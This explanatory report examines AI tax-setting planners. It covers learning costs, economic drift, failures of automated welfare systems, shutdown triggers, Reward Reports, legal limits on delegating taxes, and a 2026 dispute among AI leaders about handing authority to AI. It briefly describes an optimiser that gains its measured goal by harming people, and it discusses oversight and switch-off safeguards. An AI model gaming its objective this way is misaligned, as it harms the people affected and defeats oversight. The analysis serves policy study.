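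When someone buys at 20 cents, the government sees only the purchase. To estimate what buyers gain at 20 cents, it has to know how many would still buy at 30, 40 or 60 cents. It can find out only by charging some people those amounts, which means sometimes setting taxes it already knows are too high.

This makes learning slow. After T people, the total welfare lost compared with the best fixed tax grows in proportion to T^(2/3). If the government could observe welfare directly, the loss would grow in proportion to T^(1/2). To cut the average loss per person to a tenth, the government therefore needs 1,000 times as many people, rather than 100 times as many.

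A government could avoid the problem by rewarding its planner for something it can count, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn, for example, that an algorithm that sets unemployment benefits to maximise employment may do so by making unemployed people as miserable as possible.

### Small steps and parallel running

Keeping tax rates within a narrow band removes much of the need to test extreme ones. The difference in welfare between two rates depends on how people respond to the rates in between, so a planner confined to 28 to 33 per cent never has to try 60 per cent. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if welfare also has a single peak and people's responses stay stable, a search can narrow in on the best rate at the faster T^(1/2) pace. However, the best rate may lie outside the band.

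The drawback is that small steps have small effects, which are harder to detect. With one-point changes instead of three-point ones, the national comparison above would take about 240 years. A randomised trial would need about 220,000 people, which is feasible for a tax authority with millions of taxpayers. For the household in the opening example, one extra point on its upper slice would cost at most $200 a year. But neighbours with the same income would pay less purely by chance, which breaks the principle of horizontal equity. The government could remove most of this unfairness by sending everyone in the higher-rate group a fixed payment equal to the group's average extra tax. The trial would still work because they would still keep less of each extra dollar.

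A planner can also run in parallel without authority. It receives the same data as the finance ministry and proposes taxes each year, while the legislature's own taxes apply. This harms nobody and can expose a planner that reacts wildly to revised figures or proposes absurd rates. The trial can't show whether the proposed taxes would have worked, because no one pays them. Officials can still test the simulator behind the planner by having it forecast each year's revenue under the taxes in force. A few years of bad forecasts would be a good reason not to go further, but good forecasts, like correct predictions of past reforms, would be only weak evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of very different taxes.

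### When the economy changes underneath the planner

Everything a planner has learned can go out of date, which engineers call drift. The Kananga trial shows a simple form of it, since better tax collectors change the best fee. A larger form could come from AI replacing workers. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculate that individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of US federal revenue in 2024. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a later RAND brief, attributes about two-thirds of revenue to taxes on labour, and estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers, who pay the most tax, would be hit hardest.

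The effect on revenue depends on who gets the money that employers no longer pay in wages. In an invented economy, wages are 60 and profits 40, with taxes of 30 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on profits. (The gap is realistic: Price and Suresh say corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour.)

| | Wages | Profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 24.0 |
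| A tenth of wages becomes profit for AI's owners | 54 | 46 | 23.1 |
| AI is sold at cost, and the savings go into lower prices | 54 | 40 | 22.2 |

In the second case, a planner that had to restore revenue and controlled only the wage tax would raise it from 30 to almost 32 per cent. That makes workers more expensive relative to machines, so firms replace more of them, and the planner raises the tax again. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) call this kind of effect exogenous feedback, in which the system changes the world outside its model and the change comes back to it as new data. Their example is a news recommender that rewards clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait. A planner trained in TaxAI could not predict the wage-tax spiral, because machines in that simulated economy cannot replace workers.

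Forecasters disagree about whether AI will erode the tax base. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, argues that this would happen only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers will find other jobs. Yale researchers quoted in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) expect AI to raise revenue, though by less than it could if the United States taxed capital differently. An interview published by Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences discusses four AI scenarios, all of which reduce the national debt, by 39 to 49 per cent of GDP over 30 years.

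The planner doesn't need the correct forecast in advance, but somebody has to notice which forecast is coming true. Price and Suresh say that even if displaced workers find similar jobs, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. A planner trained on ordinary recessions might respond to a permanent loss with a temporary tax cut. Profits are one clue because they usually fall with wages in a recession but would rise if AI's owners charged high prices. But if AI is cheap, wages, profits and prices could all fall while real output held steady, and data on dollar incomes alone would show a slump.

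Henderson and colleagues point out that most methods for handling drift only react to it, although governments often know beforehand about changes such as a new law. Officials could pause a planner before a major reform takes effect instead of waiting for the planner's results to go wrong.

### Three failures of automated administration

No government has let a planner set taxes, so the nearest evidence about real harm comes from systems that applied existing rules to individuals.

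In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials examined the high-scoring families without being told why they had scored highly. Under the authority's reading of the law, a small error, such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Officials used the model to choose whom to investigate, but the ruinous bills came from this all-or-nothing rule and the courts' refusal to allow exceptions. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality. About 40,000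 parents have since been recognised as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple averaging, not machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The program would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and send her a debt notice. She then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It wanted budget savings, and the averaging produced them by creating debts that people didn't owe. Some people won their cases at a tribunal, but the department didn't appeal those decisions,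 so no higher court ruled on the method and the notices continued.

In the United States, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit. In the researchers' simulations, choosing which of these claimants to audit so as to find the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The gap came from narrower goals, such as avoiding audits that find nothing and looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax. The IRS said in 2023 that it would cut back audits of this kind.

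These cases became famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often automated systems fail. None of the systems set a tax rate or learned by trial and error from a reward, so the cases are better evidence about the institutions around a system than about reinforcement learning itself. Each system had a goal that was easier to measure than the public's real interest, and each ran for years even though many of its victims could point to a specific mistake.

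Taxpayers would find it harder to prove a planner wrong. The Australian student could use payslips to show that her debt was false, but nobody has a document proving that a 33 per cent rate should have been 30. A planner's error would also be smaller for each person and spread over millions. One safeguard that Robodebt lacked is that a general tax schedule also applies to people with lawyers and influence, who would complain early.

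### What to record and when to stop

When a planner that keeps learning makes a bad choice, the cause may lie in its current decision rule, the data it has stored or a change in the economy. Lambert and colleagues warn that these are so entangled that it is hard to trace a failure afterwards. A government would therefore have to save the decision rule, the stored data and the economic figures every year, keeping the figures as they stood on the day, before later revisions. It should also record the planner's forecast, the taxes it proposed, the taxes that took effect, and who approved or changed them.

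Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that designers could make a system switch itself off and alert a person when some measure passes a threshold, though they question whether this is enough oversight. For a tax planner, switching off would mean returning to a fixed schedule that the legislature had already passed and kept up to date with inflation. The threshold is hard to choose. If revenue forecasts are typically off by 3 per cent, for example, and a flawed tax schedule loses another 3 per cent:

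| Return to the fixed schedule if revenue is | False alarms with a sound planner | Average time to catch the flawed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% below forecast | One every 6 years | 2 years |
| 6% below forecast | One every 44 years | 6 years |

Keeping a random group of taxpayers on the fixed schedule would work better. A recession would affect both groups, so the difference between them would mostly reflect the planner's taxes. The planner could also lose its authority under triggers that don't depend on results, such as when incomes or prices move outside the range in its training data, or when it has set a rate at the edge of its allowed band for several years in a row. Taxpayers could also try to game any trigger based on revenue. If the fixed schedule has a lower top rate, people who pay the top rate have a reason to delay income until the trigger fires.

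Going back to the old taxes doesn't undo what happened under the new ones. If a planner overcharges a poor family by $600, a refund a year later with 4 per cent interest comes to $624, but a family that covered the gap with a credit card at 30 per cent owes $780. A firm that closed or moved abroad may not return. Dutch parents who lost their homes received money years later, when some of their children had already grown up.

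Human approval can fail as a safeguard without anyone noticing. From 2014 Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could overrule it, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The program may have been nearly always right, but staff with long queues and little guidance also had good reason to accept its decisions without checking them. An official who approves a planner's good proposals for ten years gets no practice at spotting a bad one. A finance ministry could have reviewers write down their own forecasts before they see the planner's, and could occasionally give them a deliberately faulty tax schedule to test whether anyone objects.

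### Reward Reports

Zheng and colleagues ask anyone who uses the AI Economist to publish a model card and a data sheet, which are standard descriptions of a trained model and its data. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that such documents don't suit systems that change after release, even if designers issue a new one for each version. A model card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong.

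Their alternative, the Reward Report, is a document that designers keep updating for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, its goal, the people and institutions it affects, its technical design, its evaluation and its maintenance. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) explains that designers use the section on goals to describe performance measures and ways the system could fail, and the section on institutions to describe how the system will stay accountable to outsiders. The report ends with a log of every change and the reason for it.

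For a tax planner, one log entry might record that the designers had raised the assumed elasticity from 0.25 to 0.4 after a trial, who approved the change, and what result would lead them to reverse it. That change alone would cut the best flat tax in the toy economy from 60 to 43 per cent, but without the log it would appear only as one altered number in a simulator.

Nobody has tested Reward Reports on anything like a tax system. The published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic simulation, and the designers fill in the reports themselves. Gilbert (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, hopes that regulators will use them to hold designers liable for harm, which requires a regulator with the power to do so. Robodebt went ahead despite advice on file from government lawyers, given in 2014, that its way of averaging people's income did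 not fit the law.

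## Who may delegate taxation, and who answers for the result

The income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful because no statute allowed it. A reinforcement-learning system that sets taxes would also need a statute to authorize it, and many constitutions limit how much taxing power a statute can delegate.

### Why legislatures hold the power to tax

The main reason is consent. A tax takes people's money whether or not they individually agree, so the agreement has to come from representatives they can vote out. In the 1630s Charles I of England raised taxes without Parliament, which helped cause a civil war, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 banned the practice. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives, whose members face voters every two years. Its framers had just fought a revolution partly over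 "taxation without representation", as the US Supreme Court noted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

Control of money also gives a legislature power over the rest of government, because a ruler who can tax without parliament's consent has little need of a parliament. A planner run by the executive would weaken that control even if it set sensible rates.

### The American test

Congress may delegate a power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning that it states the general policy and the limits of the authority. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine justices applied this test to a charge on phone companies that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter by dividing the programme's expected costs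 by the companies' expected revenue. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2 per cent, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

The Court rejected the challengers' argument that Congress must set a numerical limit on any tax it delegates. The statute requires the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which rules out too much as well as too little, and it specifies who should benefit and which services qualify. The Court added that a numerical limit can be meaningless, since a cap of $5 trillion would let the FCC charge whatever it liked. A band from 0 to 100 per cent would likewise place no real limit on a tax rate.

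Congress could limit a planner's total revenue in the same way, by telling it to raise enough for the budget. But a planner would also decide how to divide the burden between rich and poor, whereas every phone company pays the same percentage. The Court requires more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy, so Congress would probably have to give some direction on distribution. A published social welfare function would be much more exact than "public interest", a phrase the Court has accepted. However, the Court also asks whether judges and the public can tell if an agency has followed the law, and nobody can tell from a 33 per cent rate alone whether it maximises welfare.

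The phone charge also shows how advice can take effect without an official decision. A private non-profit company, owned by an association of phone companies, prepares the figures. The Court treated it as an adviser because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. But if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the charge applies. A lower court had objected that this arrangement obscures whether Congress, the FCC or the company is responsible for the amount. A planner supplied by a private firm would raise the same objection, and an official body would at least need the final say.

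*Learning Resources* concerned a power that Congress had never clearly given. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs, raising one rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent and, the next day, to 125. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports does not allow him to tax them. Three of the six justices added that Congress delegates tariffs explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. The ruling affected over $130 billion in tariffs already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under the law with the 15 per cent limit.

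A government therefore couldn't base a planner on an old statute about modernising tax administration. The case also suggests that a mandate could be hard to revoke. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three justices, noted that on the government's reading Congress could stop the tariffs only with a majority large enough to override a veto. Congress could likewise create a planner with simple majorities and a willing president, then need two-thirds of both houses to end it if a later president liked its taxes. An expiry date in the mandate would avoid this. Without one, temporary powers can last a long time. The first emergency declared under the 1977 law, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

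### Britain and Switzerland

Britain has no constitution that ranks above Acts of Parliament, so Parliament could lawfully delegate almost any tax. It already lets the Treasury raise or lower VAT, the tax on consumption, by up to a quarter of its current rate for a year at a time. At today's rate of 20 per cent, that gives a band of 15 to 25 per cent. An increase lapses unless the House of Commons approves it within weeks, and courts can strike down an order that goes beyond what the Act allows. Income tax expires every year unless Parliament renews it, so under present law a mandate to set it would need a yearly vote.

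The Swiss constitution requires statutes to settle who pays a tax, what is taxed and how to calculate it. It also caps federal income tax at 11.5 per cent and limits VAT, and raising either cap takes a national vote. A statute that left rates entirely to a planner would conflict with these rules. Swiss courts couldn't overturn it, because they must apply even unconstitutional federal statutes. However, 50,000 voters can force a referendum on any new federal statute.

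No court in these countries has ruled on a program that sets taxes, so the table applies existing rules by analogy.

| | United States | Britain | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lawful, since Congress still votes | Lawful | Lawful |
| Band | Probably lawful if the statute states a clear goal and real limits | Lawful, and VAT already has one | Lawful if a statute fixes the limits |
| Mandate | Doubtful, especially if the goal is vague | Lawful if Parliament passes an Act | Unconstitutional if rates are left open, but voters would have to stop it |

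In all three countries, a minister or agency would have to hold the power formally, because a program can't appear before a parliament or be sued. That minister or agency should answer for the planner's taxes as if it had set them itself.

### Taxes that already move by formula

Some taxes already change without a new vote. The United States raises its income tax thresholds each year in line with prices. Britain does this by default, but Parliament can override the formula and has frozen the main thresholds since 2021. This indexing roughly preserves the tax the legislature chose.

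Switzerland's carbon levy goes further, because it responds to results. The law sets the levy on heating fuels at 36 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide and lets the government raise it to at most 120 if emissions miss their targets, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2011). The government then set out the increases in a table, which appears in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012):

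| Start of new levy | Trigger: emissions as a share of the 1990 level | Levy per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Above 79% in 2012 | 60 francs |
| 2016 | Above 76% in 2014 | 72 francs |
| 2016 | Above 78% in 2014 | 84 francs |
| 2018 | Above 73% in 2016 | 96 francs |
| 2018 | Above 76% in 2016 | 120 francs |
| 2022 | Above 67% in 2020 | 120 francs |

The levy was 84 francs in 2016 and 2017 and rose to 96 in 2018, according to Argus Media's *Switzerland closes CO2 law revision gap*. Emissions in 2020 were 31 per cent below the 1990 level instead of the required 33, so the levy rose to 120 francs in 2022, Swissinfo reported.

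People can accept a levy like this because the statute fixes the maximum and one published figure determines whether a rise is due. The two-year gap between the emissions and the higher levy gives households time to replace their boilers. Much of the money also goes back to the public and to businesses, regardless of how much energy they use, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy for businesses*. Voters also keep some control. In June 2021 they narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the maximum to 210 francs, though the law contained many other measures.

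The formula is crude because it makes no allowance for a cold winter and can only raise the levy. The government added the last row in November 2020, after most of that year's emissions had occurred, so that row could hardly have influenced them. A planner could account for the weather and cut the levy when emissions fell.

A frozen decision rule could match some of the levy's strengths, since a government can publish it, cap its results and announce its rates early. But a legislature can't usefully amend it. A member of the Swiss parliament can propose changing 76 per cent to 78, and everyone can see when that would lower the levy. If the rule is a neural network, nobody can predict how changing one of its thousands of numbers would affect a pensioner's tax. Legislators could only accept the rule, reject it or ask for retraining, and even its designers might not be able to explain the tax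 schedules it produces.

### What a taxpayer could demand

Taxpayers can usually appeal their own bill but not the rate. Two US Supreme Court cases from Denver show where courts draw the line. In 1908 the Court held that owners charged for paving their street had a right to a hearing, because the city had worked out what each of them owed. In 1915 it refused owners a hearing after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. The increase applied to everyone, so their remedy was political. A planner's general rates would resemble the 1915 increase.

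If an agency set tax rates with a reinforcement-learning planner's help, taxpayers might get more explanation than they do now. Legislatures don't have to explain their taxes, but American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, respond to comments and justify the result. A court could reject a justification that consisted only of a high score in a simulator, so the agency might need other reasons, which it may not be able to supply.

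A taxpayer could also claim that officials had applied the wrong schedule. If officials had frozen the rule and saved the data, an independent expert could check the claim by rerunning the planner. That would reveal a clerical error or tampering, but not a rule that was bad from the start.

Equal-treatment rules can limit the tax schedule itself. The Swiss constitution requires people to be taxed according to their ability to pay. In 2007 the country's highest court struck down an income tax in the canton of Obwalden whose overall rate fell for people with very high incomes. The AI Economist's zigzag schedule, with its low rates above 160 coins, could face the same objection in a canton, however well it scored. American courts are far more tolerant of unequal taxes, unless the taxes depend on a trait such as race.

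### European law on AI and personal data

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk. The list includes deciding whether a person qualifies for essential public benefits, but not setting general tax rates. The Act's right to an explanation covers only decisions about individuals. A planner that set one tax schedule for everybody would therefore probably avoid both sets of rules, while a system that withdrew a particular family's benefits would be subject to them.

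Data-protection law makes a similar distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, though national law can authorise them with safeguards. Setting a general tax rate of 33 per cent is not a decision about a particular person, but a planner would be making one if it estimated a woman's earning power from her records and cut her exemption. The cut might still count as an automated decision if an official signed it off, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

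The regulation also applies to personal records used in training. Officials would need a legal basis for using them and could use only what the purpose required. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous histograms.

These laws protect people less against decisions that affect many people than against decisions about individuals. They would place more requirements on a program that wrongly cut one family's benefits than on a planner that raised every family's taxes, so the legislature has to provide most of the protection against bad general rates.

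### Who would really be in charge

Whoever sets the welfare weights in the system's objective decides who pays. Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of their method. In a government, that freedom would be political power, and unelected people could end up holding it.

A small change in the weights can greatly benefit one person without being obvious. Suppose each person's weight in the toy economy is one divided by their untaxed income in thousands of dollars. The poorest person's weight is then 0.1, the richest person's is 0.007, and the best flat tax is 70 per cent. If an official triples the richest person's weight to 0.021, which is still the smallest of the four, the best tax falls to 62 per cent. The richest person ends up with about $8,600 more and the poorest with about $750 less. People would notice a bill that did this openly,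 but they might not notice a change of 0.014 in a settings file.

The official could also defend the result as the computer's finding. The planner would have found the best tax for those weights, so testing whether it optimises correctly would not expose the bias. Auditors would have to examine the weights and work out what the tax would have been under the old ones. Legislatures could require a vote on every change to the goal, but they would also need to vote on changes to the simulator, because assuming a higher elasticity can produce the same tax cut.

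Officials may lose the ability to set taxes themselves. After ten years under a mandate, the people who used to design tax schedules may have retired, and their successors may know only how to run the planner. A legislature could then have the legal power to end the mandate but lack the staff to write a replacement. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a general version of this, in which "we won't understand finance, we won't understand politics", as quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. A finance ministry could preserve the skill by writing its own full tax schedule every year and defending it before the legislature. This exercise would cost money, and ministers looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.

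### The case for delegation

Legislatures have these problems too. They write exemptions for industries that lobby them, rarely say whose income they value most, and can take months to respond to a recession. A planner that could set only general rates couldn't trade an exemption for a donation, but lobbyists would lobby its designers instead.

Henderson and colleagues make a broader case for formal systems in government. Many agencies already learn by trial and error when they choose whom to inspect, but they don't write down their goals. A formal system makes the trade-offs explicit and leaves data that auditors can study. The researchers argue that its errors may be easier to correct than those of informal decision-making, which tends to protect the status quo. These benefits depend on designing the system for transparency. Their examples also mostly concern inspections and audits, where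 people disagree less about the goal than they do in taxation.

Independent central banks are the best precedent for delegating taxation. The British government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The bank publishes how each member voted, and its governor must write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Independence removes politicians' temptation to cut interest rates before an election, a form of the time-inconsistency problem that also affects taxes on savings. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, suggested that an independent body could design taxes too, with elected politicians setting the broad goals.

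Rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation in the decades after the Second World War. That doesn't prove independence was the cause, because countries that particularly dislike inflation may also be more likely to protect their central banks. The protection isn't absolute. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor.

The main weakness of the comparison with central banks is that taxes redistribute more openly. A higher interest rate hurts borrowers and helps savers, but as a side effect of pursuing an inflation target that most people accept. In taxation, who pays is the central question, and there is no equivalent of the 2 per cent inflation target. There is also no monthly figure for social welfare, as there is for inflation. Central bankers, unlike a reinforcement-learning system, are people who can explain their votes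 to a parliamentary committee.

The precedent better fits a narrower job, in which an independent body could move one broad tax by a point or two to steady the economy while the legislature decided how to divide the burden between income groups. Even here, a planner might not change taxes much faster than officials can. In 2008 the British Treasury used its power to vary VAT within a band to cut the rate from 17.5 to 15 per cent one week after announcing the change. The case for a planner would depend on evidence that it chose the size and timing of changes better than officials do.

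### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, AI executives argued over handing AI much more authority than control of taxes. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

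*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

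Amodei distinguishes AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as designing a drug. In a 2024 essay he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", and noted that this could derive from human values. By his distinction, forecasting the revenue from a proposed tax is a task, while deciding whose extra dollar counts most is governing. A planner that moves rates within a band does some of both, because each change leaves some people with more money and others with less.
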